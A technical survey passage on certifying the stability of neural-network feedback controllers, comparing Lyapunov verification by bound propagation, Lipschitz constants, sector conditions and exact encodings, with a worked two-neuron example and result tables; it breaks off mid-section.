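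The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of states, as the number of points does in the grid method. Verifiers save work by cutting only the pieces that fail. They cut either the longest side or the side with the largest product of |aᵢ| and length, since that side affects the bound most. They can also split an undecided neuron into an "on" case and an "off" case. The "beta" in alpha-beta-CROWN refers to the multipliers that add these conditions to the bound. Splitting k neurons can produce 2ᵏ cases, as with binary variables. Controllers have few inputs, so their verifiers usually split the box rather than the neurons. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once.

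A bound that fails on a whole piece may still prove part of it. With α = 1, the bound in the example is ⅔x − 0.13, which is positive for x > 0.2. Only [−1, 0.2] remains. The second ReLU is always off there, so F ≥ 0.2 without any split. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) built this idea into alpha-beta-CROWN. Its relaxed version shrinks the box to the part still unproved. Its complete version also uses the leftover inequality to tighten the limits of individual neurons. This version took 0.0028 seconds per round, compared with 2.47 seconds for the solver Gurobi at similar accuracy.

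*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* also splits the box, but takes its bounds from derivatives. If the second derivatives of F have norm at most H, then on a piece with center p and radius r

F(x) ≥ F(p) + ∇F(p)·(x − p) − ½Hr²

The last term shrinks with the square of r, whereas the margin in the Lipschitz grid method shrinks only in proportion to the spacing. The bound requires smooth networks, so it does not apply to ReLU networks.

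### Posing the Lyapunov condition

The verifier takes the controller, the plant and V as a single computation graph, a list of elementary operations that leads from x to the quantity being bounded. Operations such as sine and multiplication have their own bounding lines. The single graph lets the verifier substitute bounds backward from V(x⁺) through the plant and the controller to x. The verifier can therefore account for V(x⁺) and V(x) depending on the same state. Computing a range for the control input first and then a range for the next state would lose this dependence.

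The verifier accepts only boxes, while a certificate concerns a sublevel set. For every state in a box B, it therefore checks the condition of Yang and colleagues introduced earlier:

[V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x⁺ in B] or V(x) ≥ c

A piece passes if the bounds prove either alternative on all of it. Yang and colleagues find the largest c by bisection, repeating the verification for each trial value.

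As with the other methods, the neighborhood of the target needs separate treatment because splitting does not help there. If V is smooth, its decrease at distance r from the target and the error of a linear bound on a piece of size r are both of order r². Yang and colleagues make the cuts pass through the target and leave out a small rectangle around it.

In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) instead leave out an inner sublevel set V ≤ c₁ and prove that every trajectory from the certified region enters this set in finite time and stays there. On their systems with two and four states, the inner set took up between 0.003 and 0.08 per cent of the region.

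Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, close the gap entirely. Their Lyapunov function is

V(x) = (φ(x) − φ(0))² + xᵀPx

where φ is a network with 512 tanh neurons. They choose P so that, close to the target, V matches a Lyapunov function of the linearized system. They then bound the remaining terms with the norms of the weight matrices, which gives a ball in which V provably falls. The ball shrinks as the first-layer norm grows, but even a tiny ball is useful, so crude norm bounds are good enough here. The solver dReal checks the states outside the ball, and the two proofs together show convergence to the exact target. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos tested this on two systems with two states and no controller.

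*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* also uses dReal away from the target and checks the eigenvalues of the linearized loop near it. The eigenvalues show that trajectories starting in some neighborhood of the target converge, but not how large that neighborhood is, so a complete proof also needs a bound on the nonlinear terms.

Bound propagation with case splitting cannot certify a region of attraction if the target is not an equilibrium. Li and colleagues tested a published controller for the double integrator and found that its output at the target was 0.37 instead of 0.

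### State and output feedback in 2024

Yang and colleagues used this approach for controllers that receive the full state and for those that receive only measurements. In the second case, an observer network corrects an estimate of the state at every step. The proof must then cover both the true state and the estimation error, which doubles the number of dimensions. All the networks use leaky ReLUs, whose slope for negative inputs is small and positive instead of zero.

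| System | Dimensions | Controller layers | Observer layers | V | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | none | Network: 16, 16, 8 | 33 s |
| Path tracking | 2 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | none | Network: 16, 16, 8 | 39 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 8, 8 | none | Quadratic | 1.1 hours |
| Pendulum, angle sensor only | 4 | 8, 8, 8 | 8, 8 | Quadratic | 94 s |
| Planar quadrotor, distance sensor | 8 | 8, 8 | 8, 8 | Quadratic | 8.9 hours |

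The networks are very small, and the last box covers only 10 centimeters of height error in either direction. Yang and colleagues plot the certified regions but do not give their sizes.

They also verified the networks of Wu and colleagues, who had used a mixed-integer solver. This comparison holds the networks fixed.

| Plant | States | Mixed-integer solver | alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
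| Pendulum | 2 | 7.8 s | 11.3 s |
| Path tracking | 2 | 13.3 s | 11.7 s |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | 448 s | 129 s |
| Planar drone | 6 | 1,935 s | 217 s |

Most of the time for the pendulum is spent starting the verifier. The advantage grows with the number of states and reaches a factor of nine for the drone.

The drone result has a flaw that also affects the region Wu and colleagues reported for it. Their proof was supposed to leave out only states in which every variable is within 0.1 of zero, which make up one millionth of the box. By mistake, the code left out every state in which any variable is within 0.1 of zero, which is 47 per cent of the box. Yang and colleagues used the same incorrect set to keep the times comparable. They add that the corrected code failed to train a controller for the drone, so its earlier certificate is not valid.

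### Continuous time and growing boxes

In continuous time, V must satisfy ∇V(x)·f(x, π(x)) < 0, where f gives the rate of change of the state. The verifier therefore has to bound the gradient of V as well as its value. Li and colleagues add the operations of the chain rule to the computation graph, so the same substitution applies. If V contains tanh, its gradient contains 1 − tanh², a bell-shaped curve. Fitting lines directly to this curve gives much tighter bounds than fitting lines to tanh and to the square separately and then combining them.

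The product of the gradient and the plant's equations is harder to bound. A linear bound on the product of two variables can be off by a quarter of the product of their ranges, and these errors add up across the state variables.

Li and colleagues also avoid bisection. They require V to decrease wherever its value is between an inner level c₁ and an outer level c₂, and they require the flow on the edge of the box to point inward. When the verifier finds a counterexample, it moves the nearer level just far enough to exclude that point. This only weakens the condition, so every piece that already passed still passes, and one run is enough.

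Their training method relies on a theorem by Zubov, which describes a function W that is 0 at the target, below 1 throughout the region of attraction, and tends to 1 at its edge. The set W < 1 is then ideally the whole region of attraction. The first stage approximates W, using states from both inside and outside the current estimate. It also simulates trajectories and enlarges the box to contain those that converge. For the cart with a pole, the limit on the cart's position grew from 0.4 to 4.8. The second stage removes counterexamples.

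The table gives the average size of the certified region over five training runs. It includes a method by Shi, Hsieh and Zhang that trains networks directly on the verifier's bounds. The last two columns give the time to verify the two-stage networks with dReal and with alpha-beta-CROWN. dReal is a satisfiability (SMT) solver that searches for a state violating the condition.

| System | Wu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Shi, Hsieh and Zhang | Two-stage method | dReal | alpha-beta-CROWN |
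|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | – | 1.4 | 20 | 58 | 39,265 s | 3.9 s |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 61 | 71 | 488 | 2,947 | 1,480 s | 3.6 s |
| Pendulum, weak motor | – | 217 | 306 | 1,169 | 1,709 s | 3.9 s |
| Path tracking, wide steering limit | 9 | 24 | 15 | 122 | 114 s | 3.8 s |
| Cart with a pole (four states) | 0.021 | – | 0.93 | 306 | no result | 21 hours |

On the two-state systems, alpha-beta-CROWN was 30 to 10,000 times as fast as dReal. With four states, its running time rose from 4 seconds to 21 hours, so the method still scales poorly in continuous time. The cart's figure of 0.93 comes from the only successful run of five.

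Li and colleagues also report a region about 150,000 times as large as earlier ones for a planar quadrotor with six states, but it is not certified. A gradient search found no counterexamples in it but could have missed some. They proved only that trajectories starting in the set V ≤ 0.2 never leave that set, and the proof took 58 hours. For a quadrotor with 12 states, the evidence is more than a million simulated trajectories.

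### Six states in late 2025, ten in 2026

Zhou and colleagues tested complete clipping on a harder set of 40 Lyapunov problems from the annual verification competition. It reduced the number of pieces by 96 per cent, from 142 million to 5.3 million. Total time fell by only 27 per cent, from 115 to 84 seconds, because each piece took longer to process. The competing tool PyRAT solved 15 of the 40 problems, and six other tools did not support them.

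Clipping made a bigger difference for the planar quadrotor with six states. The time limit was three days.

| Method | Quadrotor | Quadrotor, larger region |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | not finished | not finished |
| Relaxed clipping | 58 hours, 2.6 billion pieces | not finished |
| Complete clipping | 22 hours, 1.1 billion pieces | 29 hours, 1.5 billion pieces |

The 58-hour runtime matches, to the second, the one Li and colleagues report for their invariance proof, so the runs for this quadrotor probably show that trajectories stay in the set, not that they converge. The piece counts also show how quickly the computation grows with dimension. In six dimensions, an even grid with only 32 pieces along each side has 1.1 billion pieces in total.

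Harapanahalli and colleagues needed only 100 pieces for their ten-state quadrotor, but they proved contraction, meaning that nearby trajectories approach each other, rather than convergence to the target. They measure distance with a matrix M(x) that a second network computes from the state. Both this network and the controller have two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The region contracts if the symmetric part of a matrix G(x), built from M and the slopes of the closed loop, never has a positive eigenvalue.

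Bound propagation gives an interval for each of the 100 entries of G. These intervals have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of endpoints, but by a 1994 theorem of Rohn it is enough to check 2¹⁰, or 1,024, matrices, which a graphics processor does in parallel. The bounds also depend on how one writes G. In an example with a single state, the standard form of the condition gives the range [−5.75, 1.5], which does not prove contraction, while an algebraically equal form gives [−5, 0], which does. The standard form gives a wider range because it uses the same uncertain quantity more often, and bound propagation treats each use as if it could vary independently.

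Several features keep the number of pieces low. The nonlinear terms of the plant involve only thrust, roll and pitch, and Harapanahalli and colleagues split only the ranges of roll and pitch, into ten parts each. They also train both networks to make the bounds meet the contraction condition on these pieces. This condition depends on slopes, so its margin does not shrink to zero at the target as the decrease of V does, and they do not have to leave out a neighborhood of the target.

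The contracting box allows position errors of up to 10 meters, but trajectories can leave it. A remark in the paper gives a certified region of attraction that is far smaller. Around hovering flight, the limits on roll and pitch set the radius of the largest ball inside the box at 0.39. The training keeps the eigenvalues of M between 1 and 50, so convergence is certain from any state within 0.39/√50, or about 0.055, of hover, which is 5.5 centimeters for a pure position error. The true region is probably much larger, because the calculation assumes the worst possible M at every state.

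### Tighter proofs or better training

A larger certified region can come from a better proof for the same networks or from networks that are easier to certify. Few experiments change only the proof method or only the networks.

The clearest evidence that better proofs enlarge certified regions comes from networks that were not retrained. When Yang and colleagues applied their condition to the pendulum and path-tracking networks of Wu and colleagues, the certified regions grew visibly, because a region can now extend to the edge of the box instead of touching it at one point. Ledesma Martin and Pauli also enlarged a pendulum region without retraining. Yang and colleagues show still larger regions for their own networks, but they used new training as well as the new condition, and no experiment separates the two effects.

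The two-stage method changes even more at once: the training data, the box, the form of V, the verifier, and the time model, which is continuous instead of discrete. Even so, the new verifier's speed cannot explain the larger regions for the systems with two states, because dReal also completed those proofs, only more slowly. The size of the box explains part of the gain. Yang and colleagues trained the strong-motor pendulum on a box with an area of 576, so they could not have certified 2,947 with any verifier. Their own results also show how much training matters. They certified an area of 217 with the weak motor but only 71 with a motor eight times as strong, although a stronger motor can do everything a weaker one can.

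For the cart-pole system, both the training method and the verifier matter. Li and colleagues obtained no certifiable network when they replaced their sampling with random sampling or skipped the first training stage. dReal returned no result for the trained network, so without alpha-beta-CROWN it would have had no proof. But they did not run alpha-beta-CROWN on the older cart-pole networks, so we cannot tell how much of the 330-fold gain over the best earlier region came from training and how much from the verifier.

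Training also affects verification time. The tutorial by Li and colleagues reports that a planar quadrotor model trained on the verifier's own bounds was five times as fast to verify as one trained only on counterexamples.

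## One small controller certified under each bound

Published comparisons seldom apply every bound to the same network. A loop with one state and two neurons is small enough to do this by hand. The plant is

x⁺ = 1.5x + u

and the controller is

u = −(ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1)

For x between −1 and 1, only the first ReLU is on, and u = −x. Above 1 both are on and u = −1, and below −1 both are off and u = 1. The controller is therefore −x clipped to [−1, 1], which is how a linear controller behaves when its actuator has a limit.

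### The true region of attraction

As long as |x| ≤ 1, the next state is 0.5x. For x > 1, it is 1.5x − 1, which can also be written as

x⁺ − 2 = 1.5(x − 2)

So the distance from 2 grows by half at every step. A state just below 2 moves down, slowly at first, until it passes 1, and then halves at every step. From 1.9 the sequence is 1.85, 1.78, 1.66, 1.49, 1.24, 0.86, 0.43. A state at exactly 2 stays there, and one above 2 grows without bound. The same holds with the signs reversed, so the region of attraction is (−2, 2).

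No controller with the same input limits can do better, because at x ≥ 2 even the strongest input, u = −1, gives a next state of at least x. Hu (2001) studies this limit for discrete-time linear systems in general, as the set of all states that bounded inputs can steer to the origin.

V = x² decreases at every state in (−2, 2) except 0. If a method certifies a smaller interval, the shortfall comes from its description of the network, not from the choice of V.

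### Global Lipschitz constants

The hidden layer has weights 1 and 1, and the output layer has weights −1 and 1. Both matrices have norm √2, so the norm product is 2. Apart from its sign and a constant offset, the controller is the kind of ramp for which LipSDP gave a bound of 1, which is also the true Lipschitz constant. None of these values can certify a region of attraction, because a gain bound also allows u = 0, and the plant is unstable without control.

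The next attempt splits off the linear part K = −1. The remainder is

r(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1)

and the loop becomes x⁺ = 0.5x + r(x). If r has Lipschitz constant L, then |x⁺| ≤ (0.5 + L)|x|, so the proof needs L < 0.5.

| Function | Norm product | LipSDP | True constant | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | 2 | 1 | 1 | no value is enough |
| Remainder | 2 | 2 | 1 | below 0.5 |

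LipSDP halves the norm product for the controller but does not improve on it for the remainder. It allows each ReLU any slope from 0 to 1, independently of the other. In the controller, both ReLUs receive x with the same sign and enter the output with opposite signs, so one slope is subtracted from the other and the result stays between −1 and 1, whatever the biases are. In the remainder, the second ReLU receives −x and also enters with a minus sign, so its slope adds to the first and the total can reach 2 if both ReLUs are on.

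The two neurons are never active at the same time, since one needs x > 1 and the other x < −1. This depends on the biases, which the program of Fazlyab and colleagues does not include. With other biases, the same weights give ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(−x + 1), which equals 2x between −1 and 1. The program's bound must hold for this network too, so it cannot be less than 2.

Writing the remainder as the original network plus x does not change the LipSDP bound of 2, because LipSDP then allows the first ReLU to be off while the second is on.

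Even the true constant of 1 is twice the permitted value. No other choice of K would make the proof work, because for a linear plant, a global constant that passed the test would prove convergence from every state, and this system does not converge from every state.

### A local Lipschitz constant

The biases affect the bound once the proof covers only an interval |x| ≤ ε. In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, Jordan and Dimakis (2020) compute the local Lipschitz constant exactly with a mixed-integer program. For the remainder, this constant is 0 up to ε = 1 because both ReLUs are off. It jumps to 1 as soon as ε exceeds 1 because the interval then contains a piece of slope 1. The certified region is therefore |x| ≤ 1, half of the true interval. A more accurate algorithm could not enlarge it, since the constant is already exact.

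The loss arises because a Lipschitz constant must hold for every pair of points. The proof only needs a bound on the distance from r(x) to r(0) = 0, which is at most ε − 1 on |x| ≤ ε. This gives |x⁺| ≤ 0.5ε + ε − 1, which is less than ε whenever ε < 2. Each interval then maps into a smaller one, and repeating the argument proves convergence from all of (−2, 2).

The semidefinite program of Ebihara and colleagues bounds this distance too loosely for any proof beyond |x| ≤ 1, even though it models the ReLU exactly. Its inequality must hold for all x, and only the term τ(ε² − x²) enforces |x| ≤ ε. Far from the target, r(x)² grows like x², so τ must be at least 1. The term is then at least ε² at x = 0, so the resulting bound is at least ε instead of ε − 1.

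### A separate sector for each neuron

The method of Yin and colleagues works on the original controller, without splitting off K. At the target, the first ReLU receives 1 and the second −1. For |x| ≤ ε with ε > 1, the ReLU sector formulas give

first neuron: [1/ε, 1], second neuron: [0, 1 − 1/ε]

Let s₁ and s₂ be slopes from these two sectors. The next state is (1.5 − s₁ + s₂)x, and the worst case combines the smallest s₁ with the largest s₂:

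1.5 − 1/ε + (1 − 1/ε) = 2.5 − 2/ε

This is below 1 exactly when ε < 4/3, and the matrix inequality gives the same limit. At ε = 1.25, for example, a multiplier of 9 on each sector makes the inequality's left-hand side at most −0.19x² for every x.

The worst case never happens, because the first neuron has its lowest slope only at the left end of the interval and the second has its highest slope only at the right end. The sector inequalities still permit it, because any slope they allow at −x they also allow at x. At x = 4/3, the two sectors together permit an input of −0.67, which would leave the state unchanged, while the true input of −1 brings it down to 1.

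A quadratic constraint that links the two neurons can rule this out. One of the products for exact ReLU models, w₂(w₁ − v₁) ≥ 0, becomes

Δw₂(Δw₁ − x) ≥ 0

in deviations from the target. In combination with the two sectors, it allows only one neuron at a time to depart from its slope at the target. The worst case is then 1.5 − 1/ε, which is below 1 for every ε < 2. A single extra constraint thus recovers the whole region of attraction.

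### One sector for the whole remainder

A simpler way to get the same result is to treat the two ReLUs as one function. On |x| ≤ ε, the ratio r(x)/x is 0 near the target and rises to (ε − 1)/ε at the ends, so the remainder lies in the sector

[0, 1 − 1/ε]

The next state is then between 0.5x and (1.5 − 1/ε)x, and the proof again works for every ε < 2.

Control engineers call r a deadzone. *Regional stability conditions for recurrent neural network-based control systems* (2024) presents an established test for loops with saturation that uses a "generalized sector condition". The condition holds wherever every entry of Hx is between −1 and 1. With one state and H = 1/ε, it is the sector above. Because the matrix H is one of the unknowns, the solver can choose the size of the interval, so the engineer doesn't have to guess it. The paper notes that the condition applies to saturation but not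 to activation functions in general, and derives replacements for other recurrent networks.

### Exact encoding and a single cut

A mixed-integer program needs two binary variables. Of the four activation patterns, one never occurs, because the second ReLU cannot be on while the first is off. In the middle piece V changes by −0.75x², and for x > 1 it changes by

(1.5x − 1)² − x² = (0.5x − 1)(2.5x − 1)

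which is negative up to x = 2. The solver therefore confirms the decrease on every interval with ε < 2, leaving out a small neighborhood of the target where the loop is linear. At ε = 2 it returns the state 2 as a counterexample.

Before it branches, the solver cannot prove anything on such an interval. For |x| ≤ 2, the relaxed ReLUs allow any input between −0.5 and 0.5 at x = 0, although the true input there is zero. Bound propagation starts with the same problem, but one cut at the target removes it. On the right half, 0 ≤ x ≤ ε, the first ReLU is always on, and the upper line for the second is (1 − 1/ε)x. With zero as the lower line, this gives

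0.5x ≤ x⁺ ≤ (1.5 − 1/ε)x

After the cut, the separate bounds on the neurons give the exact sector of the remainder, because the left end of the interval no longer affects the right. Both lines pass through the target, so the proof here does not have to leave out a neighborhood of it.

### The same function with different weights

The clipped controller can also be written with one ReLU inside the other:

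u = ReLU(2 − ReLU(x + 1)) − 1

*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) uses this construction to show that the tightness of an analysis depends on how a network represents a function. The inner ReLU cuts off one end of the ramp and the outer ReLU the other. For this form, interval arithmetic gives the exact output range for every input interval. For the original form, it gives [−ε, ε] when |x| ≤ ε, although the output never leaves [−1, 1].

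All weights in the nested form are 1 or −1, so the norm product drops from 2 to the true value of 1. Separate sectors improve only a little. Both neurons now have the sector [1/ε, 1], and their slopes multiply, so the smallest total slope is 1/ε². The proof works only if 1.5 − 1/ε² < 1, or ε < √2. An exact output range therefore does not guarantee an exact region of attraction.

The nested form arises in verification whenever an actuator has limits. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) appends two ReLU layers to the network to clip its output, and warns that they can add conservatism because the method relaxes each ReLU separately. The extra layers add no conservatism in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2023), which represents each ReLU exactly using hybrid zonotopes, sets described with continuous and binary variables.

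The table lists the certified radius, the largest distance from the target that each proof covers or approaches.

| Description of the controller | Certified radius | Share of the true interval |
|---|---|---|
| Global Lipschitz constant, with or without K | none | 0% |
| Local Lipschitz constant of the remainder | 1 | 50% |
| Separate local sectors, original form | 1.33 | 67% |
| Separate local sectors, nested form | 1.41 | 71% |
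| Separate local sectors with one product constraint | 2 | 100% |
| Local sector of the whole remainder | 2 | 100% |
| Bound propagation with one cut at the target | 2 | 100% |
| Exact ReLU encoding | 2 | 100% |

### When the plant is less unstable

Replacing 1.5 with a number a between 1 and 2 shows how large the loss can become. For x > 1 the next state is ax − 1, which is less than x when x < 1/(a − 1), so the true radius is 1/(a − 1). With separate sectors in the original form, the worst case is a + 1 − 2/ε, which is below 1 when ε < 2/a. The local Lipschitz constant still jumps to 1 at ε = 1, so its radius remains 1.

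| a | True radius, 1/(a − 1) | Separate sectors, 2/a | Share certified by the sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 1.11 | 1.05 | 95% |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1.33 | 67% |
| 1.1 | 10 | 1.82 | 18% |
| 1.01 | 100 | 1.98 | 2% |

As a approaches 1, the plant becomes easier to control and the true region grows without limit. The certified radius still never reaches 2, because at ε = 2 the two sectors, [0.5, 1] and [0, 0.5], allow both slopes to be 0.5, which gives the zero controller again.

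The conservatism here comes from bounding the two neurons with separate sectors, which ignore the connection between them, and not from sectors as such. In the earlier loop with a = 1.1, where a single tanh neuron did what these two do together, a local sector recovered practically the whole region up to 10.

### Solver time and direction

With only two neurons, binary variables and the product constraint each recover the full region with trivial computation, so this example cannot show how much computation each description needs in a larger network. With 64 ReLUs, there are 4,032 products of the type used above. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) finds that the complexity of exact sets grows with the number of undecided ReLUs, counted over all time steps. The paper therefore offers a compromise that models only a chosen number of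 ReLUs exactly and relaxes the rest. It ranks the ReLUs by the area of the triangle that would replace their graph in the relaxation.

With one state, every certified region is an interval around the target, so the proof also cannot fail because the region is elongated in the wrong direction. In higher dimensions, a sublevel set can have the wrong shape even if the controller is described exactly. For linear systems with saturation, *Piecewise Quadratic Estimates of Domains of Attraction for Linear Systems with Saturation* (Johansson, 2002) reports significant improvements over methods based on two classical stability criteria when V can have a different quadratic formula in different parts of the state space.

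*Ball on a beam* (2010) gives a continuous-time example with four states and a limited input. The linearized system has one unstable direction, and the controller uses only the coordinate along it. The linearized system converges if and only if this coordinate starts below a fixed limit, however large the other three are. Its region of attraction is therefore an unbounded strip, which no ellipsoid can fill.

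Rewriting the network is also less effective with several inputs. Baader and colleagues prove that every monotone piecewise linear function of one input can be written as a ReLU network for which interval arithmetic gives exact bounds. For the maximum of two inputs, no finite ReLU network gives exact bounds under even the tightest relaxation that treats each neuron separately.

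## Training the weights so that cheap bounds are tight

The clipped controller can be written in two forms with the same output, but the norm product is exact for only one of them. An ordinary training loss depends only on the output, so it does not favor either form. An engineer can add a loss term or a constraint that favors the form for which the norm product is exact.

Suppose a network with one input and one hidden layer contains two neurons that both compute ReLU(x) and have output weights 10 and −10. They cancel at every x, so deleting them would not change the training loss. But they make the norm product at least 20 and the LipSDP bound at least 10. The LipSDP bound is this large because it does not depend on the biases, and with slightly different biases the pair would form a ramp of slope 10. Weight decay, the usual penalty on the sum of squared weights, would shrink the pair's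 weights, but it also shrinks weights that the controller needs.

### Layers with a built-in bound

The simplest remedy is spectral normalization, which divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm during training:

W = W̃/‖W̃‖

Every layer is then 1-Lipschitz, and so is the network. Multiplying the input and the output by √γ gives any chosen bound γ. This guarantees the bound but does not make it tight. In the earlier example with W₁ = diag(10, 0.1) and W₂ = diag(0.1, 10), normalization lowers the norm product from 100 to 1 and the true Lipschitz constant from 1 to 0.01, so the bound is still 100 times too large.

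Orthogonal layers avoid this by making all singular values equal to 1. For a square matrix, one can train an unrestricted matrix Z and compute

S = Z − Zᵀ, W = (I − S)(I + S)⁻¹

This formula, the Cayley transform, always gives an orthogonal W. Orthogonal matrices preserve the length of every vector, so only the activation functions can make the norm product loose.

A third construction, the sandwich layer, builds in the tighter reasoning of LipSDP. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* gives it as

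h⁺ = √2 AᵀΨ σ(√2 Ψ⁻¹Bh + b), with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I

where h and h⁺ are the layer's input and output, σ is the activation function and Ψ is a positive diagonal matrix. To see that the layer is 1-Lipschitz, let Δw be the change in the activation outputs and put q = √2 ΨΔw. The slope constraints of LipSDP, with the squared entries of Ψ as multipliers, give |q|² ≤ 2qᵀBΔh. Hence

|Δh⁺|² = |q|² − |Bᵀq|² ≤ 2qᵀBΔh − |Bᵀq|² ≤ |Δh|²

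The ramp ReLU(x + b) − ReLU(x) has this form, with Ψ = I and both entries of B equal to 1/√2. Its norm product is 2, so a rule that keeps the norm product at 1 would exclude these weights. The sandwich layer allows them and still guarantees a Lipschitz bound of 1, which is the ramp's true Lipschitz constant.

### Penalties based on LipSDP

An engineer can also keep ordinary layers and penalize their LipSDP bound. The difficulty is that LipSDP's matrix contains products of the unknowns once the weights are unknown too. In 2020, Pauli and colleagues fixed the multipliers T and rewrote the condition for one hidden layer as

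[−L²I, W₁ᵀT, 0; TW₁, −2T, W₂ᵀ; 0, W₂, −I] ⪯ 0

which is linear in L² and in both weight matrices. They minimize the training loss plus μL², where μ sets the importance of the bound. Because the loss suits gradient descent and the matrix condition suits a semidefinite solver, they keep two copies of the weights, W and W̄, and repeat three steps:

1. Train W on the loss plus a penalty on its distance from W̄.
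2. Solve a semidefinite program for the W̄ and L² that minimize μL² plus the same penalty, subject to the matrix condition.
3. Update the Lagrange multipliers, Y ← Y + c(W − W̄), where c > 0 is the penalty's weight, to pull the copies together.

In a variant with a prescribed L, the guarantee holds at every round, but only for W̄. That is the copy to deploy.

Fixing T adds conservatism. In 2025, ul Abdeen and colleagues removed this restriction with a loop transformation, which writes each activation's output as its input times the midpoint of its slope range, plus a remainder. After a change of variables, the condition is jointly linear in the transformed weights and the multipliers. The table compares both methods on networks that classify MNIST digits.

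| Study | Training | Lipschitz bound | Cross-entropy loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauli and colleagues | Ordinary | 96.6 | 0.09 | 96.65% |
| | Weight decay | 9.49 | 0.26 | 90.58% |
| | LipSDP penalty, fixed T | 8.74 | 0.20 | 96.45% |
| ul Abdeen and colleagues | Ordinary | 140.6 | 0.10 | 96.5% |
| | Weight decay | 15.3 | 0.27 | 90.4% |
| | LipSDP penalty, fixed T | 13.2 | 0.21 | 96.3% |
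| | Loop transformation | 9.8 | 0.18 | 97.1% |
| | Sketched norm product | 10.3 | 0.20 | 97.8% |

The LipSDP penalty lowered the bound by a factor of about 11 in both studies, with almost no loss of accuracy. Weight decay reached similar bounds but lost about six percentage points of accuracy. Part of the drop in the bounds comes from flatter functions rather than tighter bounds, but neither study computed the true Lipschitz constants needed to tell how much. Accuracy also misses many changes in the outputs, because it depends only on whether the right digit has the largest output. The cross-entropy loss, which depends on the output values themselves, roughly doubled, and this matters for a controller because those values go straight to the actuator.

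The penalty is expensive. Training took Pauli and colleagues 2,566 seconds instead of 56, for a single hidden layer of 50 neurons. For larger networks, ul Abdeen and colleagues return to the norm product and give each layer a limit τ on its squared norm. To save time, they impose the limit only through a fixed random matrix G with few columns:

Gᵀ(τI − WᵀW)G ⪰ 0

The method adds a penalty for constraint violations to the training loss. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, the resulting bound was 13.6, compared with 35.5 for an earlier method that also trains on the norm product, and accuracy was 83 per cent rather than 77 per cent. On the much larger ImageNet, training took 26 minutes and 5.4 GB of memory, while a method based on the full semidefinite program took more than 8 hours and 117 GB. But the ImageNet bound was still about 65,000, compared with 53,000 for the slower method.

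The random matrix also weakens the guarantee, because a weight matrix can have a large norm in a direction orthogonal to every column of G without being penalized. Since G stays fixed, training can push the weights into such directions. An engineer should therefore compute the full norms of the final matrices, which takes almost no time. If that check confirms the 10.3 in the table, training has brought the norm product of one network close to the LipSDP bound of another with similar accuracy.

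### Stability conditions during imitation learning

Training can include the stability condition itself instead of aiming for a small Lipschitz constant, which is only a means to a stability proof. Local sectors, for example, depend strongly on how the weights are distributed between layers. The functions tanh(2x)/2 and 10 tanh(0.1x) both have slope 1 at the target, but for |x| ≤ 1 the neuron's sector is [0.48, 1] in the first and [0.997, 1] in the second.

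*Stability-Certified Imitation Learning for Boundary Control of Reaction–Diffusion PDEs* applies this idea to an unstable process along a line, with the control input at one end. The researchers split the process into modes, two of which grow without control. A tanh network receives the amplitudes z of these two modes and imitates an MPC controller. With the certified ellipse written as zᵀPz ≤ 1, training minimizes

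η₁ × (imitation error) − η₂ log det P⁻¹

subject to a matrix inequality like that of Yin and colleagues. The second term rewards a larger ellipse. As in the LipSDP penalty, gradient steps on the weights alternate with a semidefinite program, here for P and the neurons' multipliers.

The problem is nonconvex, and the sectors change whenever the weights do, so training alone does not prove stability. The researchers therefore fix the final network, recompute its sectors and solve the stability conditions again. The network is certified only if it passes this check, which also covers the infinitely many modes that the network does not take as input, through an extra term in the Lyapunov function.

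Raising η₂ from 1 to 50 visibly enlarged the ellipse, but the network imitated MPC less closely and the state settled more slowly. The paper plots the ellipses without giving their areas. Reducing the weight of the unseen modes in the Lyapunov function to a quarter of its original value, with the network kept fixed, also enlarged the ellipse, so not all of the conservatism came from the trained weights.

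The network computes an input in 8.3 microseconds, about 2,000 times as fast as MPC. Any network of this size would be similarly fast, but this one also has a certificate. The paper also uses the norm product to prove that the closed loop has a well-defined solution. That proof only needs the Lipschitz constant to be finite, so a loose bound is enough.

### Fewer neurons that can switch

Exact methods benefit from a different property of the weights, namely that few ReLUs can switch inside the box. With pre-activation bounds l and h, a suitable penalty is the sum of

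min(−l, h)

over all undecided neurons. For the neuron input 2x₁ − x₂ + 1, with both states within 1 of zero, the bounds are [−2, 4] and the penalty is 2. Raising the bias to 3 changes the bounds to [0, 6] and removes the penalty, as does dividing both weights by 3. The neuron is then always on, so a verifier can treat it as linear.

The penalty needs a small weight in the loss, because a large one could leave no ReLU able to switch, which would make the controller affine on the whole box. Ledesma Martin and Pauli omit the binary variables of fixed neurons in their verifier, but their training loss does not encourage neurons to be fixed.

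### Lyapunov functions with a prescribed bound

The work on robust control Lyapunov functions uses Lipschitz-bounded networks for both the controller and V. It covers six continuous-time systems with disturbances, such as wind or friction, and proves that the state reaches a small neighborhood of the target. Training starts from a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard linear controller.

The bound on V makes verification cheaper. The verifier needs a limit on the second derivatives of V, which it computes from the weights. For tanh networks with orthogonal layers and a Lipschitz bound γ, this limit is at most

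0.77 γ^1.5 × (number of hidden layers)

It grows only linearly with depth. For unconstrained random networks, the corresponding limit grew much faster.

The table gives the certified region as a share of the state box and the time a graphics processor took to verify that V decreases. The last method in the comparison, neural Lyapunov control, trains networks without Lipschitz bounds.

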